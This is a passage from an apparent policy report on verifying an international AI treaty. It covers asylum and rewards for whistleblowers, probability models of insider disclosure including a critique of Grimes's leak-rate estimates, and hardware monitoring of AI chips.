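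Someone who exposed a secret project ordered by national leaders would probably have a stronger asylum claim than either man. But the host government might ask whether the home state wanted to punish the person for an opinion or for breaking secrecy laws. All countries prosecute officials who give away secrets, and refugee law does not protect people from fair prosecution for ordinary crimes. A treaty clause permitting such reports would help, because a state that jailed someone for a disclosure it had promised to allow could not easily call the punishment ordinary law enforcement. Taking money might weaken the claim by making the disclosure look like a sale.

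Article 33 of the Refugee Convention forbids governments to return refugees to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened for one of the reasons it lists. It makes an exception for refugees whom the host country has reasonable grounds to consider a danger to its security, and a host might see a weapons scientist from a rival state that way. The Convention against Torture bans returning people who would be in danger of torture, with no such exception. Neither treaty gives an informant the right to bring relatives to the host country.

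Refugee law does not protect an engineer who is still in Sichuan, because it defines refugees as people who have left their country. A foreign embassy could shelter the engineer, but China would not have to allow safe passage to the airport. Fang Lizhi, an astrophysicist wanted by the police after the 1989 Tiananmen protests, spent more than a year in the American embassy in Beijing before the government let him leave the country. In February 2012 Wang Lijun, a former police chief of Chongqing, went to the American consulate in Chengdu and told diplomats about the murder of a British businessman. He left the next day in the custody of Chinese officials, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison for defection and other crimes.

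### Pursuit abroad

Informants may still be in danger after they settle abroad. A British public inquiry found that two men acting for Russia's security service killed Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer of that service, with radioactive polonium in London in 2006.

Governments can also put pressure on people through their relatives. In 2014 China began a campaign called Fox Hunt to bring back people it accuses of crimes, mostly corruption. In 2017 its agents brought a former Wuhan official's elderly father to New Jersey to persuade the official to return to China. Someone later left a note at the official's house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men for their parts in the harassment.

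The host country can give an informant police protection and a new identity. But it cannot protect relatives in the informant's home country, and the new identity cuts the informant off from them.

### The offer to Iraqi scientists

The closest precedent for a treaty body that takes witnesses abroad is *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441*, adopted in November 2002. It let inspectors interview Iraqis inside or outside Iraq without government observers, and help interviewees and their families leave the country. The IAEA had this power for nuclear weapons, and UNMOVIC had it for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Their inspectors worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003 but interviewed nobody abroad.

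They had little success with private interviews in Baghdad either. These are UNMOVIC's running totals:

| Date in 2003 | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | No private interviews |
| 28 February | 28 | Three people had agreed after first refusing |
| 7 March | 38 | Ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week |
| 18 March | 54 | 14 private interviews held |

The January figure is from a press statement by the IAEA (2003) and UNMOVIC, and the February figure is from UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, gave the third figure in a March speech reproduced by Al-Bab. The final count is from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose, but according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, only two agreed to speak alone and without a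 tape recorder.

Blix had doubted from the start that inspectors could take people abroad if the Iraqi government objected. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003* quotes him as saying that Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated some people in earlier interviews, so he accepted the need for privacy. But Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* quotes him as saying "We are not going to abduct anybody" and that his inspectors were not "a defection agency". The Mail & Guardian's *US set to win battle over Iraqi scientists* (2003) reported his worry that if relatives outside the immediate family stayed behind, Iraq could use them to put pressure on the people who left.

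The inspectors also had nowhere to send people permanently. Before interviewing scientists abroad, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, wanted assurances that they could obtain asylum or return home safely (IAEA 2002). Cyprus was willing to put them and their families up in a hotel in Larnaca, but only for a few days.

On 10 January, two months after the resolution, Washington promised to resettle scientists who provided information, and possibly some of their relatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*. American officials estimated that 18,000 people had worked on Iraq's weapons and that about 500 might have significant information. They gave the inspectors 80 to 100 names and wanted them to start inviting about two dozen people to Cyprus the following week. The inspectors preferred to settle the arrangements first. On 7 March Blix said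 he would request interviews abroad "shortly", and the IAEA finished its arrangements just before inspections stopped.

Iraqi scientists had good reason to fear cooperating with UN inspectors. Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003) reported an allegation by Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, that Saddam had ordered the killing of any who cooperated and of their families. Wolfowitz was making the case for war, but scientists had reason to want a witness in the room even if they knew of no such order. Some insisted on recording the interview, perhaps so that they could later prove what they had said. UNMOVIC abandoned five private interviews in the first weeks of March because of conditions like this, according to the IAEA.

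More people agreed to private interviews with U.N. inspectors after the Iraqi government promised to encourage them, which made their independence doubtful. The first to speak privately was a biologist from the Iraqi unit that dealt with inspectors. Fox News' *Three Iraqi Weapons Experts Interview With U.N* quotes the White House's complaint about this choice: "The only one they are interviewing without a minder is a minder."

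These scientists' silence does not show that asylum fails to attract people who know of a violation. Investigators found no active weapons programmes after the invasion, so most of the scientists may have had nothing damaging to reveal. Revealing a violation would also have given the United States a reason to invade while the scientist's friends and relatives were still in Iraq. A treaty with milder penalties would make the choice to report easier.

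*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will be effective, partly because they have strong precedent. That precedent is strong for interviewing people where they work, but much weaker for taking them and their families to safety. A treaty body would need to secure asylum places, transport and temporary housing before anyone needed them, because arranging these in Iraq took almost as long as the inspections lasted.

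### American visas for informants

On 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors left Iraq, the Senate passed the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (U.S. Congress, 2003). It would have admitted up to 500 people who had worked on Iraqi weapons and had critical information. Relatives did not count towards the limit and could include parents, adult children and others whom the attorney general approved, which partly met Blix's concern. Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the House had failed to act on an earlier version (Congressional Record, 2003). The 2003 bill did not become law either.

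The United States already had other ways to admit informants:

| Route | Who qualifies | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| A provision of the CIA's founding legislation of 1949 | People whose admission serves national security or is essential to intelligence work | 100, including immediate family |
| S visa for criminal cases | People with reliable information about a criminal organisation | 200 informants |
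| S visa for terrorism cases | People in danger because of information they supply about terrorism | 50 informants |

The U.S. Code's limit on the 1949 route would cover only 25 informants a year if each brought a spouse and two children. S visas have more places, but the government has used few of them. Ester (2007), in *Immigration*, counted 511 informants and 332 relatives admitted between the 1995 fiscal year and May 2004, and no terrorism informants since 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonimmigrant and Immigrant Visa Categories* (2024) shows that American consulates issued no S visas in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, though these figures exclude people who received S status inside the United States.

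Beri and Baker suggest giving S visas to foreign AI whistleblowers, such as people who report chip smuggling. That could work where the smugglers are criminals under American law. An engineer who reported a foreign government's secret training run would find it harder to qualify, because a government that breaks a treaty is not obviously a criminal organisation. A treaty body also could not request the visa itself, because the request has to come from an American law enforcement agency. In 2006 the Senate passed a bill that would have opened S visas to people with critical knowledge of weapons of mass destruction and raised the limit to 1,000, but it did not become law. A similar category for treaty violations would suit these cases better than the existing ones.

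These routes serve American intelligence and law enforcement first. In a memorandum, the CIA (1949) described its provision as tied to the intelligence mission and unconnected with humanitarian immigration. The Iraqi scientists bill required people to tell the US government everything they knew about Iraq's programmes, but required only that they might be willing to talk to UN inspectors. A Chinese engineer who used such a route would have to become an American intelligence source, and Chinese prosecutors would make that allegation in any case.

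A treaty body could avoid this if several countries, preferably including some outside both rival camps, promised in advance to take in a fixed number of whistleblowers. The International Criminal Court has agreements of this kind with governments willing to take in endangered witnesses.

### Protection under other treaties

Clark and Sohn wanted their disarmament plan to include asylum for informants, but the treaties that now protect people who report wrongdoing promise much less. Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption, which China and the United States have both joined, says only that each party "shall consider" measures to protect people who report corruption in good faith to their own country's authorities. A state can therefore comply by considering such measures without adopting any, and the article would not help someone who reported to a foreign inspector.

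The Aarhus Convention, a mainly European treaty on environmental information and public participation, offers stronger protection. It forbids governments to penalise, persecute or harass people for using their rights under it. In 2021 its members created a rapid response mechanism, and the following year they elected Michel Forst, a French human rights expert, as the first special rapporteur on environmental defenders. People can complain to the rapporteur without waiting for a court case to finish. The rapporteur can then write to the government, ask it to take protective measures, use diplomatic contacts or make the case public.

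An AI treaty could create a similar office to act within hours of an arrest. The office would embarrass governments that care about their reputation, but the existing rapporteur cannot free a prisoner. Belarus shows how a closed state may react. After it dissolved an environmental group that had used the convention, the other members voted to suspend some of Belarus's rights, and Belarus withdrew from the convention in 2022. Neither China nor the United States is a member of the convention.

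### South Korea's payments to defectors

South Korea has long paid North Koreans who bring useful information or equipment. In 2017 it proposed raising the maximum reward fourfold to 1 billion won, then about $860,000. DW reported that this was the first adjustment in 20 years. NPR's *Amid Kim Jong Nam Furor, South Korea Hikes Reward for North Korean* (2017) explains that many defectors owe large sums to smugglers, and that officials thought fear of poverty in the South kept others from leaving. The average payment more than quadrupled after the increase, according to NK News' *S. Korean payouts for classified N. Korean intel quadrupled since last year*.

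Payments are usually far below the maximum. The Korea Times (2023) reports that 64 defectors shared 398 million won, about $296,000, in 2022. One received 148 million won, and the others averaged about 4 million won, or $3,000, each. Payments of that size may help someone settle, but they are unlikely to persuade a weapons scientist to risk prison.

Defectors to South Korea also have advantages that a treaty body could not easily match. South Korea regards North Koreans as its own citizens, so they do not have to prove that they are refugees, and they already speak the language. Its Ministry of Unification offers all defectors housing subsidies, training and help finding work, separately from any reward for information. This support probably matters more to most of them than an uncertain reward. A treaty body might likewise do better to guarantee an informant's family a home and an income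 for several years than to advertise a large prize.

### How large a reward should be

Beri and Baker summarise a 2016 model of whistleblower rewards by the economist and legal scholar Yehonatan Givati, in which the best reward is larger when the whistleblower has more to lose by reporting and when the wrongdoer expects to gain more from breaking the law. They expect both the loss and the gain to be high in AI, where engineers may sacrifice very well-paid careers and a violator could gain a large technical lead.

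Protection can partly replace a cash reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer expects to lose $3 million in earnings if she reports a violation and sees a 30 per cent chance that reporting will lead to a payment. She breaks even if the reward is $10 million, because 0.30 × $10 million = $3 million. If anonymity and a guaranteed job cut her expected loss to $1 million, a reward of about $3.3 million is enough. Money is a poor substitute for protection when the person reporting is likely to face life in prison, though some people might accept that risk if their family abroad received the reward.

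The reward also needs an upper limit. If a company faced a fine of $10 million and the informant received $12 million, the two could arrange a violation together, pay the fine, collect the reward and share the extra $2 million. In Givati's model, the reward is therefore smaller than the sanction. This limit should rarely matter when a government has ordered a serious violation, since exposure could damage its trade or security far more than any reward would make up for. It matters more for minor breaches that carry little or no penalty, because a government could have a loyal employee report one and collect the money.

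### Who would pay

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, so a reward of $10 million would require a fine of $33 million to $100 million. Most arms control bodies cannot fine a state. They can suspend its rights or refer the case to the Security Council, and other governments can impose sanctions. These measures may cost the violator billions, but they raise no money to pay an informant. Szilard wanted the accused government to pay the award, which assumes that it would comply.

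The European Union has partly solved this problem. In 2021 its Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for disobeying an order about the discipline of judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. A treaty body could do something similar if each party deposited, say, $500 million when it joined. But somebody would first have to rule that a violation had occurred. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, China or the United States could veto the inspection needed to confirm an informant's report, so the informant might never be paid.

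Members could instead pay into a common reward fund, which would not depend on punishing anyone. A rival government could also pay rewards from its own budget. Kwon reports in *US State Department Offers Up to 6.1 Billion KRW Reward for Tips* that the department has offered up to $5 million for information on North Korean cyber activity that funds weapons. A rival government's budget is the quickest source of money, but rewards from it look most like payment for spying.

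### Liars, conscience and spying

Rewards may encourage people to invent violations. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to punishment. Suppose a company could gain $18 million by cheating and faces a $50 million fine if caught. If investigators catch 40 per cent of cheats and never punish an honest company, cheating adds $20 million to the company's expected fines, so it is better off complying. If false reports also cause investigators to fine honest companies 10 per cent of the time, cheating raises the risk of a fine by only 30 percentage points. That adds $15 million to expected fines, which is less than the gain, so cheating becomes profitable. Paying only for confirmed violations, as Baker and colleagues propose, would limit this damage.

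A treaty body cannot delay asylum in the same way, because informants are in danger as soon as they report. But asylum is also a reward, and Curveball may have invented his laboratories to get it. American rules could make this problem worse. S visa holders have a reason to exaggerate, because they can become permanent residents only if their information contributes substantially to a successful investigation or helps prevent terrorism. The Iraqi scientists bill would have made people give up most of their rights to contest deportation until they became permanent residents. It would be safer to protect anyone who reports honestly, even if they are mistaken, and to make only payment depend on the result.

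Payment might also discourage people who would have acted from conscience. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found conflicting experimental evidence but concluded that rewards make people more likely to report overall. They also cite interviews with 26 whistleblowers from the pharmaceutical industry, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although the law entitled them to 15 to 25 per cent of any money recovered. Those interviews could not include anyone who had been put off by the prospect of money. A treaty body could let informants refuse the reward or give it to charity, which might satisfy some of them.

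The objection that rewards look like paid espionage is harder to answer. Iraq accused the United States of trying to bribe its scientists to give false evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Wants Iraqi Scientists Questioned* reports that American officials had urged the UN to recruit arms specialists from around the world as interviewers so that the plan would not look like a CIA operation, and that they wanted scientists to be able to say they had not betrayed Iraq.

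A treaty could support that defence if the accused government had agreed in advance to the reward amounts, the facts people could disclose and the body that would pay. An informant could then argue that the money came from an institution their country had joined. This might convince colleagues, foreign courts and an asylum officer, but it would be less likely to convince the security service of a government that was already breaking the treaty.

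## Estimating the chance that an insider exposes a covert programme

Rotblat and the sceptics disagree partly about how likely one person who knows about a covert programme is to disclose it in a given year. Nobody has measured this reporting rate well. Probability theory cannot supply it, but can show how the chance of exposure depends on the rate and on the programme's size and length, and how reassured a government should be when it hears no reports.

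### From one person to a whole programme

Suppose that n people know about a violation and that each has a chance r of disclosing it in any year. Over T years, the average number of disclosures to expect is r × n × T. If disclosures are independent and the rate stays constant, they follow the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events. The chance of no disclosure at all is then exp(−rnT), which means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rnT. The detection probability is the chance of at least one disclosure:

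**1 − exp(−rnT)**

The risk depends only on the product of the three numbers. A project with 500 people that lasts two years runs the same risk as one with 100 people that lasts ten, because both involve 1,000 person-years.

Each assumption can fail in practice:

- **Independence.** The formula treats every person as a separate chance of disclosure. Colleagues who share a cause, or a fear of the same police force, tend to stay silent together.
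- **A constant rate.** People may be readier to talk when they first understand the project, or after they leave it. If the rate changes, the expected disclosures for each year have to be added up separately.
- **A report that people believe.** If only half of disclosures convince anyone, the effective rate is r/2. Delay matters too. If a disclosure takes 18 months to reach the public, as Thomas Tamm's did, only those made in the first six months of a two-year project will expose it in time.

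The count n should cover only people who understand that the project is a violation, including those who have left, since they still know the secret.

### Four leaks per million person-years

The best-known estimate of the rate comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examined whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. Grimes took three American secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and inferred a rate. The last column of the table applies each rate to a two-year covert programme with 500 people.

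| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million person-years | Chance that 500 people leak within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 0.4% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 0.4% |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 | 22% |

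Grimes used the lowest rate, about four leaks per million person-years, to favour the conspiracy theories. Even so, he calculated that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA would almost certainly have been exposed within four years. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable".

Grimes called a conspiracy "untenable" once its chance of exposure reached 5 per cent, and calculated that a secret shared by 1,257 people would reach that threshold in ten years. That risk might worry a conspirator, but a treaty partner would hardly rely on such a small chance of detection. At the same rate per person, a secret shared by 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. The study's main conclusion therefore does not support the idea that somebody would soon expose a covert AI programme with a few hundred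 staff.

### What the critics found

Grimes also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die or disappear, but his formula for these was wrong. A reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out that some of the curves rose and then fell. The curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out, which cannot fall over time. The formula treated a group that had shrunk to half its size as if it had been that small from the start.

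The right method adds up the risk from each year as the group shrinks. In one of Grimes's examples, 5,000 people share a secret, each has a five-in-a-million chance of leaking it in a given year, and their number halves every ten years. The original formula gave a maximum exposure risk of 12 per cent, reached after 14 years. The correct figure by then is about 20 per cent, and it keeps rising towards 30 per cent.

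In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) repaired the formula and kept the conclusions, because they had assumed groups of constant size. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) agreed that the mistake made little difference to the conclusions, but argued that the corrected model was only a standard probability curve with improbable numbers. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates of the rate were better than none.

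Grimes's formula also distorts the results for large programmes, though not for small ones, because it never lets the expected number of leaks exceed one per unit of time. The result for a large programme therefore depends on the unit chosen. His 2016 paper uses years and calculates that a conspiracy involving 714,000 drug company employees would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in just over three years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks and calculates only 45 weeks for 887,000 employees, although its yearly rate is practically the same. The simpler formula, 1 − exp(−rnT), does not have this problem.

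Grimes's data are a more serious weakness than his algebra. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) objects that he drew his rate only from secrets that came out. A fair estimate would divide exposures by all the person-years spent keeping secrets, including secrets that were never exposed. Grimes's three exposures occurred over about 350,000 person-years, a rate of 8.6 per million. If unexposed secrets accounted for another three million person-years, the rate would fall to 0.9 per million. Nobody knows the real figure, because successful secrets do not appear in the record.

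The headcounts, by contrast, make the estimated leak rate per person too low. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be about 100 times higher, and the chance that at least one of 500 people leaks within two years would be 34 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. Grimes overcounted deliberately, to keep the rate low. Nobody can measure either error, so the estimate might be far too high or far too low.

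Hagen also disputes the length Grimes used for the Tuskegee study. Grimes counted from 1947, the year he judged that withholding penicillin had made the study unethical, but the doctors had been deceiving their patients since 1932. Counting all 40 years would lower the rate from 4.2 to 2.6 per million. But Hagen goes too far in treating this one long-lived secret as proof that the calculation fails. At Grimes's own rate, a secret shared by 6,700 people would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years.

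Hagen's examples of people who spoke without effect are more relevant to a treaty. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Edward Snowden did. Hagen argues that Snowden succeeded because he had proof. A treaty body with the right to inspect could do more with a report like Klein's than a newspaper could, so the same willingness to talk might expose covert programmes more often under a treaty.

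The Manhattan Project shows that insiders can talk often without exposing a programme to the public. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports that the project led to more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures. Even if the project had employed its peak workforce of nearly 129,000 for three full years, that would be about four investigations per 1,000 person-years, roughly 1,000 times Grimes's rate. Yet the public learned of the bomb only when the government announced it.

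### What two years of silence is worth

No reliable rate exists, so it is best to try several. The following examples use illustrative rates of 0.001 for an open state, meaning that one insider in 1,000 reports each year, and 0.0001 for a closed state. Past cases where the number of fully informed people is roughly known give some support for the general size of these rates. Dividing one disclosure by the person-years that preceded it gives about 0.0002 for both the Soviet germ weapons programme and Israel's nuclear weapons plant, and somewhat under 0.001 for the American wiretapping. These cases were all exposed, so they probably overstate the usual rate. They also do not show a tenfold gap between open and closed states, which is purely an assumption.

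| | Open state (r = 0.001) | Closed state (r = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability over two years, 500 people | 63% | 9.5% |
| Time until detection is as likely as not, 500 people | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| Suspicion after two silent years, starting from 20% | 8% | 18% |
| Detection probability over two years, 50 people | 9.5% | 1% |

The third row uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is running a covert programme. Out of 1,000 such situations, 200 would involve a violation and 800 would not. In the open state, insiders would expose 126 of the 200 violations within two years, leaving 74 hidden. There would therefore be silence in 874 situations, and 74 of those, or 8 per cent, would involve a violation. In the closed state, 181 violations would stay hidden,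 so the chance of a violation after two years of silence would still be 18 per cent.

A closed state that is complying may still have to admit more inspectors to reassure a rival, because the absence of whistleblower reports from such a state is only weak evidence of compliance.

Under this formula, the earlier bargaining example also looks optimistic. In that example, raising the closed state's exposure from 5 to 9 per cent a month was enough to make a deal possible. If insiders were the only source of exposure, the reporting rate in a programme of 500 people would have to rise from about 0.0012 to 0.0023 to produce that change. At a rate of 0.0001, the monthly chance of exposure would be only 0.4 per cent.

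### How many people build an AI model?

The contributor lists that Baker and colleagues counted give a rough value for n. A newer Google report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) names only 60 contributors to a South Korean model. The last two columns show the formula's result if everyone listed knew that the project broke a treaty.

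| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Detection in two years, r = 0.001 | Detection in two years, r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 25 | 60 | 11% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 | 44% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 | 92% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Not counted | 3,295 | Over 99% | 48% |

Companies decide for themselves whom to credit, so the lists are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's figures leave out Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. The lists also cover commercial products meant for sale to millions of people. A government that wanted a powerful model only for its own use could do without many of these contributors, and might tell only the core team what the model was for.

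Automation has not yet shortened the published lists of contributors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 50 researchers and engineers whose first names begin with the letters A to H, and the report on its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists 83. A company may hire more people because AI makes each of them more productive, or it may have started to credit a larger share of its staff, so the growth does not show that a covert programme would need as many people.

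If AI systems did most of the work and a programme needed 50 people instead of 500, the chance of detection in the open state would fall from 63 to 9.5 per cent, the same as for a full staff in the closed state. To reach a 90 per cent chance of detection within two years, about one insider in 43 would have to report each year, compared with one in 434 for a staff of 500. Automation could also shorten the project. If 50 people finished it in six months, the chance that one of them would expose it before then would be only 2.5 per cent.

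Smaller staffs would narrow the difference between the two states' chances of exposure from 54 percentage points to less than nine. The open state would have less reason to complain of one-sided transparency, but only because insiders would no longer provide much assurance about either state.

A large hidden data centre still needs builders, electricians and suppliers, which limits how far n can fall. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) recommends whistleblower programmes as a complement to other ways of finding such sites. Staff turnover also adds to the number of people who know. Of the 60 contributors to A.X K1, ten had changed affiliation by the time its report appeared. If a secret team of 50 replaced ten people a year, 100 people would know about it after five years, and half of them would no longer be under the project's daily supervision. But copies of an AI system can replace departing staff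 without adding anyone who might talk. Scher notes that AI systems are also considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

### When everyone is loyal

Differences between individuals matter little in a large staff if they are spread at random, since a few talkative people make up for many discreet ones. Differences between whole programmes matter much more. Suppose that staff in half of all covert programmes never report, while those in the other half have a reporting rate of 0.002 per person per year. The average rate is still 0.001. But with 500 people over two years, the probability of detection is zero in the first half and 86 per cent in the second. The average is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if every programme had a rate of 0.001.

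A more general version lets each programme have its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves for positive quantities, whose spread depends on a number k. A small k means that most programmes have very low rates and a few have high ones. Averaging the basic formula over all the possible rates gives:

**1 − (1 + rnT/k)^(−k)**

In this formula, r is the average rate. When k is very large, all programmes are alike and the result is the same as before. With rnT = 1 and k = 0.5, the detection probability is 1 − 3^(−0.5), or 42 per cent. After two silent years, a suspicion of 20 per cent would fall to about 13 per cent, rather than 8, because the silence could be due to loyal staff as well as to the absence of a programme.

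Adding people also raises the chance of detection less than Rotblat's argument from numbers implies. If insiders act independently and report at a rate of 0.001 per person per year, a 90 per cent chance of detection requires about 2,300 person-years. With k = 0.5, it requires 49,500, or almost 25,000 people over two years, because most of the extra people would belong to programmes whose staff were unlikely to talk anyway.

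Vetting lowers the average rate as well. If 25 people in a staff of 500 each have a 2 per cent yearly chance of reporting and the rest would never report, the detection probability over two years is again 63 per cent. If security officers identify 20 of the 25 and replace them with loyal staff, the probability falls to 18 per cent, although the programme still has 500 staff.

A treaty might screen out some potential whistleblowers before the violator vets its staff. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the total effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. The people who carried on would be those least troubled by breaking the rules. But a ban would also make the violation obvious to staff whom the government had forced into the work, and some of them might report it.

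### False alarms and second reports

Insiders can also be wrong. Suppose that in any two-year period, every state has a 10 per cent chance of attracting a credible but false report, whether or not it is cheating. A government that initially sees a 20 per cent chance of cheating should raise its estimate to 63 per cent after a report about the open state, but only to 32 per cent after one about the closed state. Genuine reports from the closed state are so rare that a large share of its reports would be false.

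This result depends on false reports being equally common in both states. If fear of punishment made false reports ten times rarer in the closed state, one report there would raise suspicion to 72 per cent. A report from someone who risked prison to make it could therefore be stronger evidence than one from an open state. A report from an exile who wants asylum or a change of government would deserve less weight, as Curveball showed.

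A second report is valuable if it is independent of the first. Suppose the engineers and the construction crew are separate groups of 500 people with the same chances of genuine and false reports. If one report came from each group, suspicion of the open state would rise from 63 to 92 per cent, and suspicion of the closed state from 32 to 46 per cent. But if there were an even chance that the second source was repeating the first, suspicion of the open state would reach only 72 per cent.

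False alarms, which make a deal harder to sustain, also add up over time. A compliant state with a 10 per cent chance of facing a credible false accusation in each two-year period would have a 65 per cent chance of facing at least one over 20 years.

### Data that would pin down the rate

A better estimate of r would start from secret programmes rather than from leaks or famous whistleblowers. Governments eventually declassify many programmes that never leaked, and their files often record how many people had clearance and for how long. Researchers could take every known programme of one type that began in, say, the 1960s, count the person-years before declassification or exposure, and divide the number of exposures by the total person-years. They would still miss programmes that remain secret, but they would leave out far fewer programmes than Grimes did.

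Estimating the rate of exposure would require a large sample. If a group of programmes produced one exposure, the highest plausible rate would be about 220 times the lowest. With ten exposures, it would be about four times the lowest. A lack of reports can also put an upper limit on the rate. About 3,000 person-years without a report would rule out a rate above 0.001 per person-year with 95 per cent confidence, but ruling out a rate above 0.0001 would take about 30,000.

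Several kinds of record would help to separate the steps between knowing a secret and exposing it:

- Clearance lists that distinguish people who understood a programme from those who only worked on it would give a better value for n.
- Files of leak investigations and complaints to inspectors general would show how often people tried to speak, including those whom nobody believed.
- Dates of first contact and public exposure would show how much time a treaty body could save.
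- Groups of reports from the same programme would show how strongly colleagues influence one another, and so give an estimate of k.

From 2027, California must publish figures that will give the number of whistleblower reports at AI companies. To calculate a reporting rate, researchers will also need to know how many employees the law covers. That rate would apply to staff who report their employers, not their governments.

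Closed states are the most important to study and also the hardest. The archives of fallen governments may record how many people the security services caught trying to pass on secrets. Interviewers could also ask former weapons scientists how many colleagues knew about a violation and whether any of them considered reporting it. Szilard's experiment with hidden weapons would measure the reporting rate more directly, but only for reports that the government had invited.

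## How far monitoring of AI chips can replace insiders

A power meter works the same way under a closed regime as under an open one. If instruments could account for every AI chip, treaty partners would have little reason to care whether a country's engineers were free to speak. Instruments may eventually account for nearly all the chips at declared data centres. They are much worse at accounting for unregistered chips, and only the staff involved might know about some ways of defeating the instruments.

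### Security features inside the chip

Monitoring can begin inside the chip with secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues explain that this software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets a verifier run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic.

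A more ambitious design would make chips stop working unless the verifier regularly renewed their licences. A hidden data centre would soon become useless without anyone having to report it. But this would work only on chips built with the feature, and it might let one government switch off another's computers.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have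 to trust chips that its rival may have designed or made.

### Meters and taps

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can attach them to existing chips and design them for security instead of speed. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts check whether it fits the declared work. Other sensors record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If a company declares work for 5,000 chips but the meters record enough power for 8,000, the company has to explain the difference. The verifier can also rerun random segments of a declared training run on computers that both sides have secured, to see whether the results match.

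Such measurements are imprecise. If the meters had a 5 per cent margin of error, a site with 100,000 chips could divert nearly 5,000 to secret work. The best taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, and a tap reveals little about encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The governments would need purpose-built devices and a data centre that both sides had checked.

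Imperfect monitors might still deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a verifier has to catch a secretly cheating government only once. If a monitor had a 10 per cent chance of detecting each forbidden job, it would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting at least one of 30. But this assumes that the chance of detecting each job is independent of the others. A technical flaw that hides one job would probably hide all 30, and the verifier might learn of it only from someone who had helped exploit it.

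### Tracking chips from the factory

A verifier could also track chips from manufacture to destruction by checking random samples against a register. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this technically feasible because so few companies can make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not practical today. If tracking worked, a hidden stockpile could not grow, and inspectors would have to search for old chips only when the treaty began.

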